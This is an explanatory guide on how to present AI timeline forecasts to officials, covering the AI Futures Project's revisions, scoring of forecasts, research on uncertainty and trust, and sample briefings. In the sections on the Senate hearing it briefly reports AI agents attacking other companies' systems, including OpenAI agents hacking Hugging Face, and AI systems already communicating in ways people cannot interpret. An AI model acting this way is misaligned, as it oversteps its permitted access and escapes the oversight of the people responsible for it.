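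*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had already doubled their speed and that full automation would mean a twentyfold increase. The gain over unaided speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, this would take 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. If each doubling took 3.6 months, the date would be November 2027. Changing the doubling time by six weeks moves the date by six months, so a forecast revision of a few months doesn't need a dramatic cause.

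The revision of 10 November followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution had multiplied the pace by 1.7. In August, they had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive distribution. A year earlier, they had pushed their dates back because they assumed AI would do less to speed up research, and that assumption now looked wrong.

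They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All six authors concluded that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, the group's forecast for the same milestone was "likely" in 2027. A reader who mixed up the milestones could miss this change, because Kokotajlo's August median for Automated Coder was also in 2027, in November.

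### The title, the text and the headline

Lifland and colleagues called their November post *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Their text supports the claim that this will probably start in 2027, but only if nobody deliberately slows development, and the title omits that condition. The case is weaker for TED-AI, which is AI that matches top experts. At the lower end of their range, it is more likely to miss 2027 than to arrive by then.

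"After All" was also a poor choice. It implies that the group had predicted 2027, withdrawn the prediction and was now confirming it. After the press errors in January, the authors had good reason to be careful. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility.

Nine days later, the defence news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline continues "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". "May" is more cautious than the forecasters' "will". But "as soon as next year" gives a defence planner only the early end of the forecast, with no odds. Superintelligence is also a more advanced milestone than TED-AI. The opening quotation makes a revision sound like a confession, which can discourage forecasters from revising their forecasts.

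### A median can move when nobody changes their mind

In the example distribution, the median is 7.1 years from January 2027, in early 2034. Suppose two years pass, AI hasn't arrived, and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The 16% of the probability that fell in those years has gone, and the forecaster has to rescale the remaining 84% to 100%. The new median is the date at which the original curve reaches

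16% + (84% / 2) = 58%

which is mid-2036. A reporter could truthfully write that the forecast had slipped by more than two years, although the forecaster's view is exactly what it was. The median wait has barely changed, from 7.1 years to 7.4, and the chance of arrival within the next five years is still 40%, as in the example of the postponed regulator.

A real change of mind can also produce the headline "AGI delayed by two years". Suppose that in January 2027 the forecaster reads some discouraging research and raises the halfway point in the formula from six years to eight. The median rises from 7.1 to 9.5 years, which again puts it in mid-2036. This time the chance of AGI within five years does fall, but only from 40% to 31%. A minister whose regulator takes five years to set up would still face nearly a one-in-three chance of being too late, so the headline would be a bad reason to stop.

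The median is this sensitive to modest revisions because the curve is fairly flat around it. Each year near 2034 holds only about 4% of the probability, so moving about eight percentage points from before the old median to after it shifts the median by more than two years.

### What people expect after one revision

People tend to assume a forecast that has changed once will keep changing in the same direction. *Forecasting forecasts* (Hohle and Teigen, 2015) tested this in five studies of natural hazards and climate change. In one, 243 Americans read that the estimated chance of about 3°C of warming by 2100 had either risen from 60% to 70% or fallen from 80% to 70%. They then guessed the next forecast, due in ten years. Roughly seven in ten expected the change to continue, and only 10% expected the forecast to stay at 70%.

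In another of the studies, people read estimates of the earthquake risk in several towns. One town's estimate had risen from 20% to 35%, and another's had fallen from 60% to 45%. On average, people guessed that the next estimates would be 40% for the first town and 38% for the second, so a single revision to each estimate was enough for them to expect the safer town to become the riskier one.

Hohle and Teigen consider this a mistake, because a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. The example distribution follows this rule. It gives a 40% chance of arrival by January 2032. There is a 16% chance that AI will have arrived by January 2029, which would raise that figure to 100%, and an 84% chance that it won't have, which would lower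 it to 28%. The weighted average is 40%. The forecaster can therefore predict that the chance of arrival by a fixed date will fall for as long as AI hasn't arrived.

Real forecasters don't always follow the rule. Mowshowitz complains that many people should have made their November updates months earlier. If forecasters are habitually slow to update, it makes some sense to expect their next revision to go in the same direction. To test this explanation, Hohle and Teigen told half their American participants that the forecasts came from a computer model, so human reluctance to revise would not be a factor. The effect remained, so people weren't simply correcting for that reluctance.

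The AI Futures Project's record shows the risk of extrapolating from past revisions to a forecast. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times, from 2060 to 2031. His next revision added two years. Kokotajlo's median moved later several times between February 2025 and January 2026, then moved earlier in April 2026. Officials who had extended either trend would have been wrong about the direction of the next revision.

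Asking people to think harder may not help. *When probabilities change* (Hohle and Teigen, 2019) reported that the effect persisted when participants considered the forecast more deliberately. Showing several past revisions, in both directions, may work better, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI timelines. The participants in the 2015 studies were students and online volunteers, and officials may be more used to seeing forecasts go up and down.

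Forecasters might also worry that changing a forecast reduces trust in them, and it does, a little. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020), students used snow forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday to decide whether schools should close on Wednesday. After learning how much snow fell, they rated their trust on a six-point scale.

| Comparison | Average trust | Difference, in standard deviations |
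|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's forecast matched Monday's, or differed from it | 3.21, or 3.07 | 0.24 |
| Tuesday's forecast turned out right, or wrong | 3.35, or 2.93 | 0.79 |

Being wrong reduced trust about three times as much as being inconsistent did. Burgeno and Joslyn advise forecasters against keeping an old forecast just to appear consistent. They describe a windstorm predicted for Washington State in October 2016, when forecasters refrained from downgrading their warning even after the danger had begun to recede, and critics then accused them of gross exaggeration.

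That advice applies to AI forecasts too, but it is less reassuring there. The students found out who was right after each decision, so a forecaster could repair the damage by being accurate. It may take years to find out whether an AI forecaster was right. Until then, officials can judge forecasters only by how often they change their minds and how well they explain the changes, so the explanation matters more.

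### How to set out a revision

A useful revision keeps the milestone and dates the same, shows the old and new chances side by side, and gives the reason for the change. If much time has passed, it also needs a column showing what the old forecast would now imply, given that the milestone hasn't been reached. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the chances changed because time passed or because the forecasters changed their minds.

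Suppose the forecaster behind the example distribution reports again in January 2029. Advanced AI hasn't arrived, and the same discouraging research has led the forecaster to move the halfway point from six years after January 2027 to eight.

| AI has arrived by | January 2027 forecast | The same forecast after two years without arrival | New forecast, January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2032 | 40% | 28% | 23% |
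| January 2034 | 50% | 40% | 34% |
| January 2037 | 60% | 52% | 46% |
| Never | 10% | 12% | 11% |

The chance of arrival by January 2032 has fallen by 17 points, 12 because two years have passed without arrival and five because of the new research. The median has moved from early 2034 to mid-2038, but only part of that shift is a change of mind, and readers of a headline about a four-year delay would think all of it was. The chance of no arrival has fallen by a point in the last column because two years without arrival are less surprising if progress is slow, and so are weaker evidence that advanced AI will never arrive.

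For the November update, a briefer could write:

*Six forecasters at the AI Futures Project now give a 35–65% chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows its development. In January 2026, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance at between 10% and 28%. The main reason for the change is an outside estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as before.*

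The second sentence gives a range because Kokotajlo's published January figures don't allow a more precise estimate of the chance. It still conveys the size of the change better than any comparison of years could. The briefer should also check whether the condition has changed. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who thought the earlier forecasts allowed for slowdowns would overestimate how far the forecasters had moved.

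Publishing forecasts on a fixed schedule also helps, because officials who see a few uneventful updates are less likely to treat every revision as a crisis. The group aims to update every quarter, and its August post reported that little had changed.

### Scoring a forecast when its year passes

Once the named year is over, people usually grade the forecast as a hit or a miss. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and marks it as falsified in 2000. But a forecast of slightly over 50% leaves almost a 50% chance that the event won't happen, so the failure counts against Good's judgement without proving it wrong. The site also lists Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine with average human intelligence was three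 to eight years away. Minsky gave no odds, so it is fair to call that forecast a miss.

Tallies of hits and misses have a similar problem. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a site that grades prominent public predictions, had settled five forecasts and found that one came true. That is a very poor record if the forecasters were certain, but it is what we would expect if each had given a 20% chance. A tally also treats a forecast that came true nine months late the same as one that was wrong by decades. Todd found that things AI company leaders expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months, so their forecasts are unreliable as deadlines but still useful for planning.

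To score a probability forecast, an official should first check whether the event happened as originally defined, and whether any condition, such as no deliberate slowdown, held. The official then squares the difference between the stated chance and the result, as with the earlier January 2029 forecasts, and compares the scores of forecasters who answered the same question.

In April 2025, the AI 2027 team gave roughly a 30% chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027. Suppose a sceptic gave 5%.

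| Result at the end of 2027 | Team's score (30%) | Sceptic's score (5%) | Trust in the team afterwards, if both started equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not arrived | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 42% |
| Arrived | 0.49 | 0.90 | 86% |

The last column is calculated from the probability each side gave to the actual outcome. If powerful AI hasn't arrived, the calculation is 70 / (70 + 95), or 42%. Reaching the end of 2027 without powerful AI would therefore be weak evidence against the team, while its arrival would be strong evidence for the team. Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten to treat the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about four chances in five that events would go more slowly.

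The November forecast would score worse if 2027 ends with no slowdown and no TED-AI. A forecaster who said 35% would score 0.12 and one who said 65% would score 0.42, where lower is better. Anyone then writing about the group should score both forecasts, not just the one that suits their argument.

Scoring many forecasts gives a better test. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Three questions each asked for the chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of a particular risk. The median answers were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Two of the medians were above 50%, so counting hits gives two out of three. Averaging the squared gaps between the medians and the outcomes gives 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by answering 50% every time. The organisers left a fourth question unscored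 because OpenAI had dropped that risk category.

The survey also shows why good short-term forecasts don't validate a long timeline. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.

If a forecaster's median years are unbiased, about half the events should come earlier and half later. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an Asterisk magazine article on an older survey of AI experts, reports that six milestones came before the experts' 50% dates and six came after. This even split is consistent with unbiased forecasts, but twelve milestones are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

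Officials can check a forecast before the named year passes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with events and found that progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026 their preliminary figure was about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

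This is more informative than waiting to see whether the forecast comes true in 2027, because a forecast running somewhat slow and one that has failed completely would both miss the deadline. But the figure depends on the method. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories raised it from about 65% to 75% or more. The forecasters were also grading their own work. Progress can be behind on most measures but ahead on the one that matters most for what comes next. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario.

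### When naming a year is fair

A single year is a fair summary if the forecast is as narrow as listeners will assume. If Ord is right that listeners allow for about a year either side, a briefer can check this by adding up the forecast's probability within that two-year window. A sensible minimum is 80%, though at that level someone who plans around the year would still be wrong one time in five. This threshold is a judgement, and higher-stakes decisions would need a higher one.

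Few long-range forecasts could pass the test for naming a single year. The example distribution has a median seven years away and a spread of a factor of 3.3, which would have to shrink to about 1.1 to pass. The factor could be 1.3 for a median three years away, and 2.3 for a median one year away. A forecaster can be quite uncertain about a milestone expected next year and still name the year fairly, because an error of a factor of two would then be only a year or so.

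The August forecasts for Automated Coder show how much this depends on the forecaster. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. A curve of the same type as the example distribution fits those dates closely and puts about 73% of the probability within a year of his median. That is just short of the threshold, so "late 2027" would be a slightly overconfident summary of his forecast. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Less than 20% of the probability falls within a year of his median, so summarizing his forecast as "2030" would be seriously misleading.

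The 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 in the November figures isn't enough to justify naming 2027. A listener who hears 2027 will probably also allow for 2028, so a briefer would also need to know the chance of arrival by the end of 2028. If that chance were above 80%, the briefer could fairly say "probably by the end of 2028, unless governments or companies slow development" and give the percentage alongside.

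## Write the briefing and answer the demand for one year

Somebody will ask for a year, however carefully a briefer prepares the odds. There are good reasons to want one, and the briefer should understand them before drafting a reply.

### The case for a single date

A single year is easy to remember and repeat. A minister who hears "2030" in a meeting can pass it on accurately, which is much less likely with four dates and four percentages.

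A date can also make a warning sound urgent. When the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence, International Business Times ran the headline *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026), followed by a line about lawmakers demanding action. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reports that the Republican senator acted in light of concerns that had peaked that week, after a former Anthropic researcher said leading companies knew AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

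It is hard to know how much the date contributed. Hundreds of AI agents had just attacked another company's systems, which might have prompted an investigation anyway. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, an early date generally did not make the public more concerned.

Evidence of what AI can already do may convey urgency as well as a predicted year, without the risk of a missed date. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) gives a good example. Asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Anthropic's Claude made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

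A range can also sound evasive. One reader of Ord's essay told him that when they answered "I really don't know" and then gave a range of 2030 to 2040, most people thought the answer was hopelessly vague.

Research on advice gives this worry some support. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, review studies showing that people often assume a confident adviser knows more. People also tend to prefer overconfident advisers to accurate ones when they can't easily check who was right. AI timelines are hard to check, so a company executive who names a year may impress a minister more than a forecaster who gives odds.

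Rude (2023) predicts that people will find exact forecasts more credible when the answer seems knowable, and ranges more credible when it seems to depend on chance. If so, an official who suspects that AI companies privately know the date will be harder to satisfy with a range.

These are good arguments for being brief and stating the odds confidently, but weaker arguments for naming a year, because people are likely to remember a much narrower forecast than the forecaster made.

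### What stated uncertainty does to trust

Forecasters often fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them their audience's trust. Whether it does depends largely on how they put it.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Both additions made the number seem less certain, as they should, but the vague sentence did much more damage to trust.

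The researchers then tried a range on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an unemployment story. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the estimate noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the number or the statisticians any less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

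Those experiments concerned present facts. Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) describes how Lauren Howe and colleagues tested a forecast on 1,174 American adults. Some participants read that seas would rise about four feet in a century. Others also read that the rise could be as little as one foot or as much as seven. Half of all participants then read that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways.

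Gaertig and Simmons ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants to test whether people act on uncertain forecasts. In most of the studies, people predicted sports results and could then replace their own prediction with a statistical model's. They earned money for accuracy. Some saw only the model's best guess, such as 45 points in a football game, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points.

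| Subject | What people read | Result, compared with an estimate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics and other facts | Estimate with a range | Trust in the number 0.15 standard deviations lower, trust in the source about the same |
| Statistics and other facts | Estimate that "could be higher or lower" | Trust in the number 0.55 standard deviations lower, trust in the source 0.21 lower |
| Sea level | Estimate with best and worst cases | High trust in scientists 7.9 percentage points more common |
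| Sea level | The same, plus unpredictable storm surges | High trust in scientists 4.9 percentage points less common |
| Sports | Best guess with a range | People chose the forecast about 3 percentage points more often |

The sports result was small and statistically significant in only about half the studies. It also held when the advice was random, so a range can make even a bad forecast more persuasive.

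Eleven earlier studies help explain why some hedges backfire. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". People did not mind advisers who gave ranges or probabilities, and tended to choose them over advisers who claimed certainty. However, they disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

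The reader who wrote to Ord may therefore have lost people by saying "I really don't know" rather than by giving a range. A briefer should say "there is a 40% chance by January 2032" in the same tone as any other fact, without adding "it's all very uncertain".

The storm surge result is more awkward, because AI timelines have similar complications. A war over Taiwan could disrupt chip production, and new laws could slow development. Leaving these out would be misleading, but a briefer can often put a limit on them. "Forecasters give a 19% chance that deliberate slowing delays this by a year or more" is better than "government action could change everything". A range need not make a warning sound less urgent. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe found that people who read both the best and the worst case also considered sea level rise a more serious problem.

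None of these experiments used AI dates or tested ministers, and their ranges were narrower. The top of the sea level range was seven times the bottom, while the top of the example distribution's 80% interval is more than twenty times the bottom. People might lose patience with a range that wide, which is another reason to give odds for fixed dates.

Some people also react badly to a range, which average results don't show. Across several studies in the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A briefer presenting to a committee of twenty can expect a few members to see a range in this negative way.

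Giving a range of probabilities may also protect the forecaster later. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, gave people mock intelligence forecasts with either a single probability or a range. After the event, people tended to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible if the forecast had included a range. A forecaster who thinks the chance of AGI by 2032 is between 30% and 50% could say so, although this gives the audience a second layer of uncertainty to understand.

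The best argument against ranges is that people read into them what they want to believe, as they did with global warming. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found this even after accounting for people's skill with numbers and general reasoning ability, so a clever minister can do it too. Printing the odds for each date makes this harder.

### A forecast before the Senate

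On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI agents that attack computer systems. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the text of the five-minute speech that senators heard in the room. He also submitted written testimony.

He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were starting to train AI to do the whole research process, and that his team thought they could succeed "any year now". He added, "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028."

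That is better than most public forecasts because it gives a probability with an exact date, separates his opinion from his team's, and openly calls the number a guess. Senators can take "any year now" as a warning not to count on having time, but the phrase alone could mean a 5% or a 40% chance each year. With the second sentence, a listener can work out that it means roughly a one-in-four chance each year, if the risk is spread evenly until the end of 2028.

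The speech left out how the other half of the probability was spread over later years. Automated research might be very likely by 2031, or there might be a large chance that it takes decades. A senator drafting a law that needs four years to come into force would want to know which. Kokotajlo also didn't define success precisely. His group has a strict definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher, but a senator couldn't have known whether he was using it.

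Most importantly, the speech didn't mention that the forecasts by Kokotajlo's group assume no intervention to move computing power away from AI research. He recommended such a move a few minutes later. He cited estimates that the two companies use about half of their computing power for AI research, and said that cutting this to 10%, for example, would significantly slow their race to automate research. A senator could easily have taken 2028 as a forecast that already allowed for whatever Congress might do.

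He could have covered most of this in about ten more seconds: "That's if nobody slows them down. And there's some chance, maybe one in *N*, that it takes more than ten years." The *N* stands for a number that only Kokotajlo could give.

The forecast was also out of date within six weeks. By then, he and his colleagues thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027. Anyone quoting the testimony in December should give its date.

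Reporters repeated other parts of the hearing more readily than the odds. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Kokotajlo's line about "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs" without attaching his 50% to it. It also reports that another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said companies could fully automate AI researchers within two years. Both men were describing similar periods, but "could" doesn't show how likely Hobbhahn thought this was.

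In Liu's account, the senators responded by talking about China, not dates. Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if America did, while Ruben Gallego doubted that Beijing would let AI agents operate unchecked. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a similar discussion, in which Hawley focused on making companies pay for damage and Democrats on mandatory safety standards. Neither account is evidence that the forecast failed, because the hearing was about an attack that had already happened and the odds took up one sentence of one speech.

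When Gallego asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways that people couldn't clearly interpret, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." He could be that exact because researchers had already seen this happen.

Kokotajlo had also warned that the industry might think it had solved a problem when it had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". Five days after the Senate hearing, the phrase "more likely than not" was in the headline of a Fortune story about former AI insiders testifying in New York, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). That headline gives odds but no date, while "at risk by 2030" and "within two years" leave out the odds.

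A briefer should therefore state the date and its probability in one short phrase that a reporter can quote whole, such as "one chance in six by January 2029." If they are in separate sentences, a reporter may quote only one. Putting the full phrase in the press release also helps. Gustafson and Rice cite research showing that caveats in scientific press releases lead to more caveats in the resulting news stories.

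### A one-page briefing

The sample briefing below uses the example distribution, so its odds are invented. It is for a minister who must decide whether to set up an AI regulator and pass emergency powers. The minister's country has little influence over the pace of AI development.

> **When might AI match top human experts?** On 1 January 2027, our forecasting team judged that there is a 16% chance that AI able to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist by January 2029, a 40% chance by January 2032 and a 60% chance by January 2037. Each figure includes the earlier ones. There is a 30% chance that this AI arrives later, and a 10% chance that it never does. "Cognitive tasks" means mental work such as law, engineering design and scientific research, but not physical work. The AI need not be cheap or on sale. These odds allow for the chance that other governments,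 or the companies, slow AI development. The evidence is limited. The main reason to expect early arrival is that AI is already speeding up AI research. The main reason to expect late arrival is that AI has improved fastest in mathematics and coding, where computers can check its answers, and may improve more slowly elsewhere. The regulator would take five years to set up. If work starts now, there is a 40% chance that this AI arrives first. If work starts in January 2029, the chance is 50%. Emergency powers would take one year, and if work on them starts now, there is a 6% chance that they come too late. We recommend starting both now, but you could accept these odds and still decide that the regulator is not worth its cost. We would raise the odds of early arrival if independent evaluators found that AI was doing most of the research at a leading company. We would lower them if AI stopped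 improving at work that computers cannot check. We will update this forecast on 1 April 2027.

The page leaves out the median year, early 2034, because the minister doesn't need it for either decision and would probably remember it. The sentence about limited evidence has its own paragraph so nobody takes it to mean early arrival is unlikely.

If the briefing is for a minister who can affect the pace of AI development, the odds should assume that nobody slows it. The writer should then add that assumption to the paragraph on whose judgement the odds reflect, and move that paragraph up beside the numbers.

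### The 30-second answer

A witness or adviser may have time for only a few sentences. At an ordinary speaking pace, this takes about half a minute:

*"AI that can match top experts at almost any mental work has about one chance in six of arriving within two years, two in five within five years, and three in five within ten. There's one chance in ten that it never arrives. So we should put the quick protections in place now and start on the slow ones, knowing that they might come too late, or that we might not need them for decades."*

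Fractions with different denominators are easy to say aloud, but "16, 40 and 60 chances in 100" is clearer for a listener taking notes. If there is time for only one sentence, the briefer can keep the first and last dates and say "one chance in six within two years, and three in five within ten."

Ord suggested something even shorter to the reader who had asked him for help: leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This is better than a bare range because it gives one date to worry about and another by which arrival is likely, and it is easy to remember. The reader thought it could work for policymakers, though less well with friends.

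Its weakness is that it states the odds vaguely. "Can't rule out" could mean a 1% chance or a 30% one, and "probably" is almost as vague. Ord's own July forecast has a median of 2038, which would make the chance of arrival before 2040 only a little over half. "Leading forecasters" also suggests that the forecasters agree, when they don't.

Using numbers fixes the first problem without making the sentence longer. With the example distribution, the sentence becomes, "There's a one in four chance that it happens before 2030, and a two in three chance before 2040." This still leaves out the chance that advanced AI never arrives, which a briefer should add if anyone asks a follow-up question.

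### "Just give me a year"

A flat refusal can sound like the "not sure" that people dislike in advisers. It also ignores a reasonable need, since a minister may have to put a date in a plan. A better reply offers a date that the minister can use:

*"Any single year I gave you would probably be wrong, but I can give you a deadline. If you can accept one chance in four of being too late, have your protections in place by January 2030. If you can only accept one chance in ten, it's the middle of 2028."*

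This works because the two dates are deadlines for the government, not predictions about AI. It also gives the minister back the decision about how much risk to accept, which is the minister's to make. If the protections can't be ready in time, the briefer should say so immediately.

Some ministers will ask again. The next reply could be:

*"The likeliest year is 2028, and there's a 90% chance that it's not 2028."*

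The second half of that sentence is memorable enough that people may repeat it along with the year. The sentence is still risky in front of reporters, who could print only the first half.

If a form has space for only one date, the briefer can write "even odds by early 2034" and refuse to let anyone shorten it to "2034". For a contingency plan, "10% chance by mid-2028" is better. In both cases, the probability must go in the same box as the date.

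An official might object that a chief executive had no trouble naming a year. The briefer can ask what odds the executive put on that year. If the executive gave none, the official can't tell whether the executive's forecast conflicts with the briefer's.

### Test it on readers

A draft that seems clear to its author may still mislead. Dieckmann and colleagues found substantial differences in how people pictured the same numerical range, so testing the draft on one colleague isn't enough. If a fifth of readers would misunderstand something, five test readers have a 67% chance of including at least one who does, and ten have an 89% chance.

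The testers should resemble the real audience, such as private secretaries, legislative staff and officials from other departments, rather than AI specialists, who already know what the forecast means. They should include both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. If the two groups remember different odds for the same date, the text leaves too much open to interpretation.

After they have read the page, the briefer should take it away and ask them:

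- What would you tell a colleague about this?
- What is the chance that this AI will exist by January 2029, and by January 2037?
- If it arrived in 15 years, would that prove the forecast wrong? Why?

The question about a colleague comes first because the other two contain hints. It tests what people remember without help, and a single year is supposedly easier to remember. The correct chances are 16% and 60%, and close answers count. Arrival in 15 years would not prove the forecast wrong, because the forecast gives a 30% chance that AI won't have arrived by then.

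| Wrong answer | Likely cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| "AI is coming in 2032" | The reader remembered a date without its odds | Put each date and its odds in one short phrase, and cut dates that don't affect the decision |
| "Nobody knows when it's coming" | General warnings about uncertainty drowned out the numbers | Cut the warnings and start with the odds |
| "40% of experts expect it by 2032" | The reader took a probability for a poll | Name the forecaster and write "a 40% chance" |
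| "There's no real chance by 2029" | The reader rounded 16% down to nothing | Write "one chance in six" and put that date first |
| "The numbers add up to more than 100%" | The reader took cumulative chances for separate ones | Write "has arrived by" beside each date, or use the 20-dot chart |
| "Yes, 15 years would prove it wrong" | The reader heard 60% within ten years as a deadline | Put the chance of late arrival beside the 60%, and remove words like "expected" and "on track" |
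| "No, because nothing could prove it wrong" | The reader thinks the odds commit the forecaster to nothing | Explain how the team will score the forecast in January 2029 |

That last reader gave the right answer for the wrong reason, which is why the briefer should ask "why?"

The briefer should test the spoken answer separately, for example by saying it once to somebody who hasn't seen the page and asking them to repeat it an hour later. A press officer can also write the headline they would expect from a hurried reporter. If that headline contains a year and no odds, the briefer should rewrite the sentence it came from.

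The briefer should try the corrected version on new readers, because the first group already knows the answers.
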